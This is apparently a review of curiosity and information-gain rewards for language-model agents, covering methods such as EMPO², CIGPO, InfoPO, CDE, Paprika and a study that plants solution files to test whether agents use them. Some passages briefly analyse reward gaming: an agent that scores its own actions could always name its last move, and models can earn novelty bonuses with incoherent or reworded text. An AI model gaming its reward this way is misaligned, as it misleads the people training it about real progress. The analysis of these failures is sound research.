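Exact matching suits ALFWorld because the game builds its replies from fixed templates. On a real website, one changed advertisement would make the whole page count as new. *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead compares observations by the similarity of their embeddings and gives a bonus of $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of similar states in memory.

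Liu, Kim and colleagues designed EMPO² to fix a failure they had seen in ScienceWorld. An agent trained with GRPO had to turn on a red light bulb in another room, but it kept trying to focus on the missing bulb instead of looking for it, and its score stopped improving. EMPO² combines a bonus for new observations with written tips that the agent draws from its past attempts. It scored 128.6% higher than GRPO in ScienceWorld and 11.3% higher in WebShop. Those gains are for the whole method. For the bonus alone, the researchers show that it keeps the policy's entropy higher.

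In *Joint Agent Memory and Exploration Learning via Novelty Signals*, Tian, Weng and colleagues (2026) count an action in their web apps as new if it runs program code that no earlier action has run. They keep the record of executed code when the app restarts, since otherwise an agent could cycle through a few states and collect the same reward repeatedly.

They used this signal to select training data, not as a reward during reinforcement learning. A general-purpose language model explored 86 apps, and they kept each episode up to the last step that ran new code. A smaller agent then learned to imitate those steps. In ten unfamiliar apps, on average, 20.7 of its 50 steps ran new code, compared with 8.4 and 5.9 for two open agents of similar size. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with the full history in its prompt, averaged 19.9 from text alone and 20.9 with screenshots. The test uses the same measure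 as the training filter, so the result shows that the agent explores more widely, not that it uses the apps better.

A novelty bonus may add little where the agent already varies its behaviour. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained a search agent with a bonus of 0.1 for retrieving a set of documents that no other attempt in the batch had retrieved. The agent improved less than one trained on task reward alone, though its run was cut short. The untrained model already tried 40 to 45 different sequences of queries per problem, so it had no loops for the bonus to break.

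New observations can also be useless, and information-gain rewards try to pay only for those that matter. *CIGPO* (2026) trains agents that read evidence over several turns before answering a question $q$. After each piece of evidence, the agent earns

$$\Delta_t = \log p_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid q, e_{\le t}) - \log p_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid q, e_{<t}),$$

where $e_{\le t}$ is the evidence up to turn $t$ and $y^*$ is the correct answer. If a document raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.1 to 0.4, the reward is 1.39. A frozen copy of the model computes the probabilities, so the reward doesn't drift as the agent changes. The method works only where the trainer already knows the answer.

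For part of its reward, *InfoPO* (2026) computes the probability of the agent's next action twice, once with the latest observation and once with that observation masked, and rewards the difference. This requires no reference answer. An observation that doesn't affect the next action earns about zero. High rewards went mostly to steps relevant to the task. However, the reward measures only influence on the agent, so a misleading observation could earn as much as an accurate one.

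### Asking which action caused a change

An agent that knows how its world works should also be able to reason backwards, from a change to the action behind it. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction*, turn this into a reward for a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. After each move, the agent describes the new image. It then scores every possible action from −5 to 5 for how likely that action is to have led from the previous description to this one. With $v(a)$ as the score of action $a$ and $a_t$ as the action it really took, the reward is

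$$r_t^{\text{int}} = \frac{v(a_t) - \max_{a \neq a_t} v(a)}{10}.$$

In one Sokoban game, the agent had moved right. It gave "up" a score of −1, "down" and "left" 0, and "right" 5, which earned it a reward of $(5-0)/10 = 0.5$. If it had given "left" 5 and "right" −5, it would have earned $(-5-5)/10 = -1$. The system multiplies this reward by 0.1 in Sokoban and 0.05 elsewhere, then adds the result to the task reward for the move.

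This reward favours changes that the agent can explain, unlike curiosity based on prediction error, which rewards surprises. Pushing against a wall should receive little reward, because nothing moves and any blocked direction would explain that equally well. Since the reward favours actions with distinctive effects, it resembles empowerment more than surprise. In Sokoban, the share of the agent's actions that had a useful effect rose above 95%, compared with a peak of about 80% for VAGEN, which only predicts forwards.

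The agent succeeded 81% of the time on average across nine tests, which included Sokoban, FrozenLake, navigation and a robot arm, compared with 71% for VAGEN. Both systems also used another language model to judge the agent's reasoning. In simpler versions without the judge, the agent averaged 76% and VAGEN 56%.

How much of this comes from the reward is unclear. The paper's table of settings lists no consistency reward for the simpler version, which would mean that just asking the agent to look back added 20 points. But in the tests of the reward's weight, an agent that does receive the reward gets the same Sokoban score, 58%.

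If the agent can see its own history when it answers the backward question, it can copy the last action instead of inferring it. With the history visible, success in Sokoban was 39%, slightly below VAGEN's 41%. Success rose to 58% when Liu, Zhang and colleagues based the scoring on the two descriptions alone. Hiding the history may not prevent every shortcut, because the same model acts and scores. In principle, it could always move right and always name "right" as the cause.

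### Curiosity about the model's own text

All the rewards so far depend on something the environment returned. Other methods compute curiosity from the text the model writes.

*CDE* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2025) trains models on mathematics problems with two curiosity bonuses. The first is the average negative log-probability of the tokens in a response, so it is larger for responses the model was less likely to produce. The second uses several value heads, each trained on a different sample of past attempts, and is larger when their estimates differ more, which suggests that the response is unfamiliar. With Qwen3-4B-Base, the first bonus raised average accuracy on four sets of problems from 48.2% with plain GRPO to 50.6%. The second raised it from 46.5% with plain PPO to 48.6%.

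*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sun, Chai and colleagues, 2025) presents CD-RLHF, a method meant to restore the variety that models lose when they train on human preferences. A small network predicts the language model's next internal state from its current state and the token it has just chosen. The prediction error becomes a reward, unless the token was the model's most probable choice. When Gemma-2B summarised online posts, a measure of distinct phrases rose from 0.21 to 0.28, still below the 0.40 recorded before preference training. The quality score rose slightly, from 0.90 to 0.95.

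An agent can earn either bonus without learning anything about its environment. Both methods treat each token as an action, so the transitions are fully predictable and only the model's own behaviour can be surprising. An agent in a kitchen could earn a bonus for writing "I shall convey the mug to the refrigerator" and then issue the same command as always. An agent that uses ordinary words to open a drawer may still find something unexpected inside. Yang and colleagues similarly criticise both methods for treating unusual wording as meaningful exploration.

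The methods do widen the range of attempts. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics contest, the first CDE bonus raised the share that the model solved at least once in 16 tries from 41.9% to 48.5%. The bonus also helped with calibration. During plain GRPO training, the model gradually became as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, but with the bonus it remained more confident in its right ones. More varied text helps an agent in an environment only if it leads to different commands.

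### When the bonus goes wrong

A model can easily earn a bonus for unusual wording by writing incoherent text. When Dai and colleagues kept their bonus at full strength throughout training, the entropy of the model's output kept fluctuating, and accuracy ended at 48.2%, the same as with no bonus. Reducing the bonus gradually gave 48.7% or 49.7%, depending on the schedule. The best result, 50.6%, came from keeping it high at first and then cutting it sharply. Sun and colleagues found that rewarding every token, instead of only the roughly one-fifth that were not the model's first choice, lowered the quality score from 0.95 to 0.88 without adding variety.

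Two other methods limit which novel outputs they reward. *Count Counts* (2025) excludes irrelevant material, such as Python code in a mathematics task where the model cannot run it. *ExTra* (2026) rewards novelty only when the answer is correct. That rule would not help an agent that has never completed its task, even though such an agent has the greatest need to explore.

Even a coherent bonus can be too large. When it is, the intrinsic reward climbs quickly and levels off during training while task success stalls or falls. Liu, Zhang and colleagues saw this when they set the weight of their consistency reward to 0.5, which cut success in Sokoban from 58% to 29%. A weight of 0.05 gave almost no benefit in Sokoban. Dupty and colleagues also found that only a narrow range worked. A penalty of 1/10 of the success reward destabilised training, and 1/100 did no better than no penalty.

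Sun and colleagues rescaled their curiosity rewards and gave them a small weight because the raw values were much larger than the task reward. Dai and colleagues cap the bonus at a fraction of the task reward, so the bonus can't turn the penalty for a wrong answer into a reward. *Count Counts* instead caps the amount novelty can add to an answer's advantage at a fixed fraction of that advantage's size.

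With GRPO, it also matters when the bonus is added, because GRPO turns rewards into advantages by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Suppose two of four answers are correct, so the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0 and the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. If one correct answer is new and gets a bonus of 1 before this step, the rewards become 2, 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages become 1.51, 0.30, −0.90 and −0.90. The other correct answer's advantage falls from 1 to 0.30, although its reward has not changed. *ExTra* therefore adds the bonus after this step, which leaves the other three advantages unchanged.

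If trivial differences between observations count as new, the agent keeps earning the bonus without reaching new places. A similarity threshold like the one in EMPO² helps, but it can also treat meaningfully different observations as the same. Dai and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they tried to count similar responses by sorting their embeddings into cells. Most responses landed in the same few cells, so the counts hardly distinguished them. Recording which code has run avoids both errors, but it requires software that can be instrumented.

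Exact matching fails when observations are random, just as visit counts do. But under Dupty and colleagues' method, an agent that watched random observations would only avoid a penalty, so noise should attract it no more than any unvisited room. The consistency reward is weak in a different way, because several actions may explain an outcome equally well when it depends partly on chance. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) proposes learning progress as the remedy, but does not test it with language models. FrozenLake, where the player normally slips in random directions, would have been a natural test for a language agent, but Liu, Zhang and colleagues turned the slipping off.

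## Training models to seek information, and testing whether they use it

A model can learn to explore without a curiosity bonus by practising tasks that require it to gather information. Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a model this way in *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, using a method called Paprika. While GLAM's agent learned how one text world works, Paprika is meant to teach a general way of gathering information that the model can use in unfamiliar environments without further changes to its weights.

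### Ten kinds of hidden fact

The tasks fall into ten groups. The last column of the table gives the share of training tasks that the model solved at least once while generating its own training data.

| Group | What the agent has to find out | Turns allowed | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty questions | A secret topic, from yes-or-no answers | 20 | 84.0% |
| Guess my city | A city, from answers to open questions | 20 | 95.8% |
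| Customer service | How to fix a customer's device or car | 20 | 96.0% |
| Murder mystery | The culprit | 20 | 95.1% |
| Wordle | A five-letter word | 6 | 45.3% |
| Mastermind | A four-digit code | 12 | 38.9% |
| Cellular automata | The rule that turns one row of 0s and 1s into the next | 6 | 73.7% |
| Battleship | Where three ships lie on a grid | 20 | 39.8% |
| Minesweeper | Which cells have no mine | 20 | 46.6% |
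| Bandit | Which of several buttons pays most often | 20 | 100.0% |

OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini plays the other side in the first four groups, and ordinary programs run the rest. Language models are unreliable at enforcing a game's rules. In one game, the agent guessed the wrong Cuban city, and GPT-4o-mini's reply named the right one. A second copy of GPT-4o-mini checks for false wins, but Tajwar and colleagues still found three faulty games among 200 recorded successes.

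### From finished games to training data

Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, attempted each training task 20 times, or 100 times for Mastermind, with sampling set to produce varied play. These attempts produced 5,260 pairs. Each pair has a good example, the attempt that succeeded in the fewest turns, and a bad example, picked at random from attempts at the same task that failed or took many more turns. The model first learned to imitate 17,181 successful games and then trained on the pairs.

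The second stage uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of one recorded game relative to another. Let $\Delta(h)$ be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the agent's words in game $h$. With $h_w$ for the good game, $h_l$ for the bad one and $\sigma$ for the logistic function, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(h_w) - \Delta(h_l)]\big) + L_{\text{imitation}}(h_w).$$

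The first term can improve even when the model becomes less likely to play the good game. For example, if training lowers the log-probability of the good game by 1 and that of the bad game by 5, the difference between them grows by 4. The imitation term discourages this by rewarding a high probability for the good game. Both terms count only the agent's words, so the model doesn't practise predicting the answers, as it would with ActObs.

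Playing the games takes more computation than updating the model, so it pays to play the useful ones. If all attempts at a task end alike, there is no good and bad game to compare. Tajwar and colleagues therefore measure a task's learning potential by the coefficient of variation,

$$\nu = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the results}}{\text{mean of the results}}.$$

In twenty questions, the result is the number of turns, and a failure counts as 20. Four games of 8, 12, 20 and 20 turns give a $\nu$ of 0.40. Four games of 4, 5, 5 and 6 turns give 0.16, and four failures give 0. The system samples from groups of similar tasks, favouring those with a high average $\nu$ and adding a bonus for groups it has seldom tried.

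The measure $\nu$ differs from MAGELLAN's learning progress, which tracks change over time. A game decided by luck would keep a high $\nu$, because its results stay widely spread however long the agent practises. Dividing by the mean also favours topics that the agent already guesses quickly, since fewer turns means a better result. Selecting topics by $\nu$ gave small gains over random selection. After three rounds of 250 topics, grouped as easy, medium or hard, average success was 1.4 percentage points higher, and the share of topics guessed at least once in four games was 3.3 points higher.

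### What a question is worth in bits

Suppose an agent considers a number of topics equally likely, and a share $p$ of them would give the answer "yes". The expected value of the question in bits is

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

A question that splits the candidates evenly yields 1 bit of information on average, the most a yes-or-no question can. Twenty such questions can distinguish about a million topics ($2^{20}$). With 64 candidates, guessing one of them first yields only 0.12 bits on average, because the answer will almost certainly be "no". *Game of Thought* (2026) derives the even split as the best strategy for this game, and *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?* (2026) prompts the model to eliminate roughly half the remaining possibilities with each question.

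In one game that Tajwar and colleagues printed, the secret animal is an orca. The table follows the trained model's questions, but the numbers of candidates are invented.

| Question | Candidates | Would be "yes" | Value in bits | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a mammal? | 64 | 32 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Does it mostly live on land? | 32 | 24 | 0.81 | No |
| Does it live in saltwater? | 8 | 6 | 0.81 | Yes |
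| Is it a carnivore? | 6 | 5 | 0.65 | Yes |
| Does it have fins? | 5 | 4 | 0.72 | Yes |
| Is it a shark? | 4 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Does it have a dorsal fin? | 4 | 3 | 0.81 | Yes |
| Is it under six feet long? | 3 | 1 | 0.92 | No |
| Is it an orca? | 2 | 1 | 1.00 | Yes |

The second answer was lucky because the "no" left 8 animals, a gain of 2 bits, while a "yes" would have left 24. The question about the shark gained no information, because a shark is not a mammal. With even splits, the agent could have named the animal after six questions, so the trained model played well but not perfectly.

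Before training, the model began by asking whether the animal, an orca, had four legs and whether it could fly. It established that the animal was a mammal only with its seventh question. It then asked whether the animal gave birth to live young, which is true of nearly all mammals, and whether it was a human, although the animal lived in water. It did not guess the orca in any of its four attempts.

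These values are the expected information gain defined earlier, measured in bits instead of nats. Paprika never computes them. Its training only favors short wins over long games and failures, and asking better questions is one way to win quickly.

In a second printed game, about prime numbers, some of the difference between the models came from one word and how the referee, GPT-4o-mini, interpreted it. The untrained model asked whether the concept exists in the real world, got a "yes", and went on to ask about weather and minerals. The trained model asked whether it exists in the physical world, got a "no", and went straight to mathematics, winning in eight questions.

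### Kinds of task the model had not practised

On new tasks from all ten groups, training raised the average success rate by 47% in relative terms, and the agent usually needed fewer turns. The model's performance on other tests dropped little. Its MMLU-Pro score, for instance, fell from 46.7 to 46.2.

To test whether the skill transfers, Tajwar and colleagues trained the model on nine groups and tested it on the tenth. For the bandit, success rose from 42.25% to 62.25%. They report results for six held-out groups, and performance improved on all six, though only minimally on Mastermind.

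Training improved the model's performance on the bandit task, which is encouraging, but the trained model still did worse than a simple rule would: press each button four times, then choose the one that paid most often. The printed version has five buttons, and the best one pays at least 20 percentage points more often than any other. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time, and the simple rule would succeed about three times in four. In a different bandit test, which scores the agent on its winnings along the way, the trained model's advantage over the untrained model shrank as the number of buttons grew.

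Formatting may also explain some of the gain. In the games run by programs, one badly formatted reply fails the whole task, and the bandit requires 21 replies. Practice with similar formats in the other groups could have helped even if the model had not become better at choosing buttons. Counting formatting failures before and after training would show how much this matters. Twenty questions has no such formatting requirement, so the improvement there must have another cause.

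Tajwar and colleagues also tested whether practice at any kind of long conversation would be enough to improve the model. They trained the same model on 100,000 ordinary conversations between GPT-4 and its users, and it got worse at the tasks. This is only weak evidence that such practice isn't enough, because the researchers suspect that this training may have damaged the model more generally.

### An answer planted in the environment

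In all of Paprika's games, the agent asks for information and then receives it. Real environments also contain useful things that nobody told the agent to look for. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, define environmental curiosity as the ability to recognise and investigate unexpected but relevant observations. They test it by solution injection, placing the complete solution to a task in the environment.

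The researchers used the first version of Terminal-Bench, SWE-Bench Verified (a set of real faults in software projects), and AppWorld, where the agent handles everyday jobs such as email and payments through simulated apps. For Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench, they put a file called solution.sh in the folder where the agent starts. In AppWorld, they added a command to the help page, with a note that it returns the complete solution to the task.

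Two measures separate finding the solution from doing something about it. An attempt counts as a discovery if the solution's name appears in the output that the agent reads. It counts as an interaction if the agent then issues a command that mentions the solution, for example to open the file. With $n$ attempts per task, of which $c$ include an interaction,

$$\text{interaction@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{tasks}}\left[1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right],$$

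which estimates the chance of at least one interaction in $k$ attempts. The formula for discovery@$k$ is the same, with discoveries in place of interactions. If an agent opens the file in three attempts out of ten, interaction@1 for that task is 0.30 and interaction@5 is 0.92.

The table gives both measures for a single attempt, in percent. Command A Reasoning, from the company Cohere, had extra training on terminal tasks.

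| Benchmark | Measure | gpt-oss-120b | GLM-4.7 | Command A Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | Discovery | 81.2 | 78.6 | 79.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | Interaction | 37.1 | 49.9 | 50.3 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Discovery | 98.2 | 53.4 | 93.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Interaction | 17.4 | 5.9 | 14.8 |
| AppWorld | Discovery | 97.5 | 100.0 | 90.8 |
| AppWorld | Interaction | 0.5 | 0.3 | 6.3 |

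Planted solutions raised gpt-oss-120b's success rate from 44.5% to 55.9% on Terminal-Bench, but by only 2.6 points on AppWorld and 1.0 on SWE-Bench. The small gain on AppWorld fits one run in which the model listed "solution" among the available apps in its reasoning, then looked up the phone app's commands instead.

Engländer and colleagues conclude that in most runs agents ignore the solutions they discover, even under the best settings. Their figures support this for SWE-Bench and AppWorld, but on Terminal-Bench only for gpt-oss-120b, which acted on 46% of its discoveries. The other two models acted on about 63% of theirs. All three models date from 2025, so the results may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

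### What changed the gap

Raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to medium to high increased interaction on Terminal-Bench from 11.1% to 27.9% to 37.1%. The agent made discoveries more often and acted on a larger share of them, up from 18% to 46%. On AppWorld, interaction stayed near zero at every level of effort.

Instructions to explore also increased interaction. On Terminal-Bench, interaction was 23.1% with the basic prompt, 29.3% when the prompt told the agent to begin by exploring, and 30.1% when it also said "Be curious". The most effective prompt, at 37.1%, told the agent that it must investigate every file it discovered before starting the main task. Even with this instruction, the agent did not investigate the file in more than half of the runs in which it saw it. The Terminal-Bench results in the table above include this instruction.

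Coding agents often have a dedicated file editor as well as the command line, and removing the editor had the most surprising effect. The next table shows interaction on SWE-Bench with and without the editor, along with success on the original tasks, which have no planted solution. SWE-agent and Terminus are programs that pass the model's commands to the computer and return the output. The version of Command A Reasoning in the table had trained on software tasks.

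| Model and program | Interaction, command line only | Interaction, with editor | Original tasks, command line only | Original tasks, with editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, SWE-agent | 16.0 | 8.4 | 5.8 | 50.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Terminus | 17.4 | 11.3 | 45.9 | – |
| Command A Reasoning, SWE-agent | 11.1 | 5.4 | 23.2 | 34.2 |
| Command A Reasoning, Terminus | 21.5 | 19.0 | 34.1 | 40.4 |

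Removing the editor roughly doubled interaction in SWE-agent and increased it less in Terminus. Engländer and colleagues suggest that an agent with an editor starts editing out of habit, whereas an agent without one has to look around first. But removing the editor also made the agents perform worse, in one case leaving the agent almost useless, and an agent that is making no progress has more reason to try an unusual file. Engländer and colleagues also write that the settings with the most curiosity give the best results on the original tasks. That is true of the prompts and of reasoning effort on Terminal-Bench, but the opposite is true of the tools.

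Investigating can also waste effort. When Engländer and colleagues encrypted the solution and left a hint explaining how to decrypt it, gpt-oss-120b succeeded on 37.9% of Terminal-Bench tasks, compared with 44.5% when they planted nothing.

### Narrow and broad training

Engländer and colleagues trained two versions of Command A Reasoning by imitation, one on AppWorld tasks and one on a much broader range of terminal tasks. They trained each version three times and tested both on AppWorld.

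| Training | Success, one attempt | Success, ten attempts | Interaction, one attempt | Interaction, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld only | 44.2 | 66.7 | 3.7 | 26.9 |
| Broad terminal tasks | 34.5 | 69.0 | 6.3 | 41.5 |

The narrowly trained model succeeded more often in a single attempt but was less likely to use the planted solution. The difference in interaction over ten attempts looks reliable, since even the worst broadly trained model (36.8%) outscored the best narrowly trained one (33.3%). The difference in success over ten attempts is only 2.3 points, little more than one task on a test that appears to have 57 tasks.

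Narrow training thus did worse than broad training, but this doesn't show that it made the model less curious. Engländer and colleagues give no score for the model before either kind of training, so training on AppWorld may have reduced interaction or just raised it less. Specialised training doesn't always do worse. On SWE-Bench, a model trained on software tasks interacted with the solution in 21.5% of attempts, compared with 14.8% for the one trained on terminal tasks.

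### Distrust, scruples or habit

An agent might have a good reason to leave a file called solution.sh alone, perhaps because it suspects a trap or considers copying the answer cheating. It might also see the name without recognizing that the file matters.

Engländer and colleagues tested whether suspicion explained why agents didn't interact with solutions they had discovered. They had GLM-4.7 read the agents' reasoning in the three turns after each such discovery. It found no attempt by gpt-oss-120b or GLM-4.7 in which the agent rejected the solution as a possible trap. On SWE-Bench, the reasoning didn't mention the solution in more than 96% of these attempts. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b's reasoning didn't mention it in 50.0% of them, and in another 44.6% mentioned it but included no plan to look. The researchers checked 50 of GLM-4.7's judgements by hand and found the quoted evidence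 correct each time.

There is weaker evidence on whether agents avoided the file because they saw using it as cheating, since the judge had no category for that reason. It would probably have classified an agent that said using the file was cheating as "prefers its own approach", a category that never exceeded 4.9%. It would have counted an agent that noticed the file but left it alone without comment as not mentioning it. Models can learn during training to avoid such shortcuts without writing down a reason.

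Several other results make scruples less likely as the main cause. Renaming the file README.md, which agents often open routinely, left interaction on Terminal-Bench at 37.5%. More reasoning led to more interaction, whereas a scrupulous agent might hold back after more thought. Over ten attempts, gpt-oss-120b used the solution at least once on 82.5% of Terminal-Bench tasks, but an agent with a settled objection would have been more consistent. The same figure on AppWorld was 5.3%, so this last argument doesn't apply there.

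Lack of ability is easier to rule out. When the prompt told the agent to find and run the file, it did so in 95.0% of attempts and solved 81.7% of the tasks. In a gentler intervention, the agent was asked, after it had seen the file, to consider whether anything it had observed could be relevant. This raised interaction with the file from 37.1% to 53.3%. Engländer and colleagues take this as evidence that agents can use the information but lack the impulse to investigate it. A message from the user might also reassure an agent that it may use what it finds, so the experiment doesn't fully distinguish inattention from reluctance to cheat. Planting something that nobody could mistake for cheating, such as an existing function that does half the job, would distinguish them better.

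Engländer and colleagues favour habit as the explanation. Agents learn from recorded successes, in which a command's output nearly always fits the plan behind it. The model learns to look for something specific and act on it, but gets no practice at changing course in response to anything else on the screen.

### Asking for information and noticing it

Paprika's model and the versions of Command A Reasoning in the injection tests learned from data selected by almost the same rule. Tajwar and colleagues treated the shortest win as the good example, and Engländer and colleagues kept only the shortest successful attempt at each task for imitation. The rule's effect on exploration depends on whether exploring shortens the task. Short wins in twenty questions tend to contain informative questions. But in a terminal task with nothing useful to discover, the shortest win contains no detours, so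 a model that imitates it learns to skip unfamiliar files.

Paprika trains the model to use what it learns, since an agent that ignores the answers in a guessing game will not guess the animal. But every message the agent receives in that game is a relevant answer to its own question, so it never has to pick one relevant line out of a page of output or abandon its plan because of that line. Practice at collecting observations may do little to teach an agent to revise its plans in response to them, which is a separate skill. Nobody has tested a Paprika model with planted solutions.

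The difference also limits what a bonus for new observations can achieve. An agent earns this bonus when a folder listing first shows solution.sh, whether or not it ever opens the file. Most agents in these tests already discovered the solution in most runs, so such a bonus would have little left to improve. InfoPO's reward addresses the problem more directly, because an agent would earn almost nothing for a file it ignores.

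Training the missing step directly has not worked so far. Engländer and colleagues tried training agents to imitate attempts that began with curious first moves, removing files partway through a task and putting them back, and inserting bad moves from which the agent had to recover. None of the three methods increased interaction. All of them used imitation, though, and GLAM's agent, trained by reinforcement learning, did better than agents trained to imitate a perfect player on the one task where Carta and colleagues compared them. Reinforcement learning in environments where an unexpected find often provides the quickest solution would be a natural next experiment.

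## Comparing curiosity signals in games and robots

WorldLLM compared several curiosity signals by how well a language model then predicted its world, but its curious explorers took far more steps than the random one. Researchers have made more even comparisons using learners without language models. The largest, *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026), put 24 intrinsic rewards into the same learning system, gave each the same number of steps, and tested how useful the resulting world models were.

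### One learning system, 24 rewards

The rewards fall into three families. Nine curiosity rewards depend on prediction error, uncertainty or learning progress. Four entropy rewards favour states unlike those the agent has already visited. Eleven competency rewards favour control over outcomes, and include versions of empowerment and methods that teach the agent skills whose results a separate network can tell apart.

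The learning system builds on DreamerV3, which trains a world model on recorded experience and lets a policy practise on event sequences the model predicts, a process called imagination. Each agent has two policies. One learns from the intrinsic reward and explores the real environment, while the other learns in imagination to complete a task. During exploration, neither the intrinsic reward nor the task reward is part of the world model's training objective, so the intrinsic reward can affect the model only through the experience the agent collects.

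The first environments were 25 tasks in which simulated bodies balance, walk or reach for things. In a second experiment, a two-legged walker explored a setting designed for standing, then had to walk and run using what it had learned. In Craftax, a fast version of the survival game Crafter, agents saw images and could gather materials and craft tools. The last environment was a simulated kitchen with a robot arm. Exploration lasted five million steps in Craftax and one million elsewhere.

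In the zero-shot test, the task policy trained only inside the world model before acting in the real environment. For the few-shot test, Keller and colleagues kept the world model and the stored experience but started a new task policy, which trained for 200,000 real steps with the walker or 500,000 in Craftax. Neither test measures prediction accuracy directly. But a policy trained only inside the world model will usually fail if that model is wrong about what the policy's actions do, so the zero-shot test reveals more about the model than GLAM's success rates did.

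### Curiosity came first, with exceptions

To compare the families, Keller and colleagues ranked all 24 rewards on six tests, two in Craftax and four with the walker. They averaged the ranks of the best four rewards in each family, using the type of world model that suited that family best. On a scale from 0 (last place) to 100 (first place), curiosity scored 83, entropy 65 and competency 53, or about fifth, ninth and twelfth place on average.

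The selection method favored curiosity over entropy. Curiosity's best four rewards were chosen from nine candidates, while entropy had only four candidates, so even its weakest counted. Competency came last despite having eleven candidates. But the agents could not use their learned skills in the task tests, and the empowerment rewards were one-step approximations. Competency's low rank is therefore evidence against these versions more than against the idea of rewarding control.

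The few-shot results show more exceptions. The table gives the average gain over an agent that had the same task practice but no earlier exploration, as a percentage of the score of an agent fully trained on the task. The averages cover the walker with joint readings, the walker with images, and Craftax, each with three types of world model.

| Reward | Family | What earns a reward | Average gain |
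|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla Curiosity | Curiosity | Error in predicting the next state | 17.7% |
| ICM | Curiosity | The same error, on features relevant to the agent's actions | 12.8% |
| C-TeC | Curiosity | Later states far from what the current state and action suggest | 0.8% |
| Disagreement | Curiosity | Disagreement among five predictors | 19.8% |
| MAX | Curiosity | A more elaborate measure of disagreement | 18.0% |
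| CIG | Curiosity | Disagreement beyond that found earlier in the sequence | 10.7% |
| RND | Curiosity | Unfamiliar states | 20.1% |
| Never Give Up | Curiosity | States unfamiliar both overall and within the episode | 23.8% |
| APT variant | Entropy | Distance from the nearest stored states | −1.7% |
| Proto-RL | Entropy | A similar distance, in features learned from stored experience | 25.8% |

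Proto-RL, an entropy reward, has the highest average here, and the other entropy reward has the lowest. Simple prediction error did better than ICM, the filtered version from Pathak and colleagues. DreamerV3's world model already compresses what the agent sees, so ICM's filter may add little. The methods also differ in other settings, so the gaps don't show that simplicity itself helps.

Never Give Up had the best few-shot result in Craftax. It multiplies two measures of novelty. One compares the current state with earlier states in the same episode. The other, RND, is the error of a network trained to reproduce the output of a fixed random network, which is high for unfamiliar states. Neither measures whether the agent mispredicted the result of its action, so Never Give Up is closer to counting visits than to rewarding surprise, although it is classed as a curiosity method. Plain prediction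 error did very well in the zero-shot test in Craftax, which is better evidence for rewarding surprise.

After 500,000 steps of task practice in Craftax, the Never Give Up agent scored 15.8, against 5.9 for an agent that started from scratch. The second agent needed about 3.1 million steps to match that score, or 6.2 times as much task practice. But the Never Give Up agent had already explored for five million steps, so it used 5.5 million in total, and practising the task from the start would have been quicker for a single task. Exploring first is worthwhile if the agent can reuse its world model for several tasks, or if task rewards are hard to obtain.

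The benefit also depended on the environment. On the 25 body-control tasks, many rewards led to zero-shot scores as high as those of agents trained on the task. In Craftax, the best reward led to only 51% of the score of agents trained on the task, and many entropy and competency rewards that had beaten random actions on the body-control tasks gave no benefit. In the kitchen, an RND agent always opened the microwave, but no agent trained with an intrinsic reward succeeded with the hinged cabinet.

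More training inside a world model could also make a policy worse at adapting. In Craftax, increasing imagined training from 5,000 to 50,000 updates improved zero-shot scores but made the agent adapt less well afterwards. At 500,000 updates, it adapted much worse and its zero-shot scores did not improve further. Keller and colleagues suggest that the model predicted familiar situations well but not those needed for further progress, so the policy became specialised in the situations the model already covered. With the walker, more imagined training improved both zero-shot performance and adaptation.

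### Children, adults and agents in Crafter

In *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026) let 26 children aged 8 to 12 and 24 adults play Crafter for up to 20 minutes, with no score and no instructions about what to achieve. They measured progress by the share of the game's achievements each player reached, such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe, and by how varied and advanced those achievements were.

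The researchers calculated entropy, information gain and empowerment from each player's recorded actions. They treated two moments as the same state if the player faced the same kind of object, carried the same items and had the same recent improvement in health, food, water or energy. They left out actions that only moved the player. Entropy was the spread of a player's time over these states.

Lidayan and colleagues calculated information gain from counts. If a player has taken action $a$ in state $s$ a total of $N_{s,a}$ times, the information collected there is $\log(1+N_{s,a})$, so the first try adds 0.69, the second 0.41 and the tenth 0.10. They averaged these additions over the actions in each episode, and then over episodes. This measures the novelty of actions as a stand-in for changes in belief. It does not depend on what the action did, so hitting the ground for the first time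 counts as much as making a first pickaxe.

Empowerment was calculated from the results each player had seen, and actions the player had not tried were counted as unpredictable. The values were summed over all states.

Entropy and empowerment rose with progress in both adults and children, but information gain did so only in adults. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that children try as many things as adults but know less about which ones are likely to work, so more of their attempts have no effect. The information gain result for adults may depend on details of the analysis. An earlier version of the study, *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025), found no consistent link between information gain and people's progress.

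These are all correlations, so they don't show that players were seeking entropy or empowerment. Part of the correlation may follow from the definitions. The items a player carries are part of the state, so a player who makes a new tool for any reason also reaches a new state. This tends to raise entropy, and also empowerment if the tool makes new results possible.

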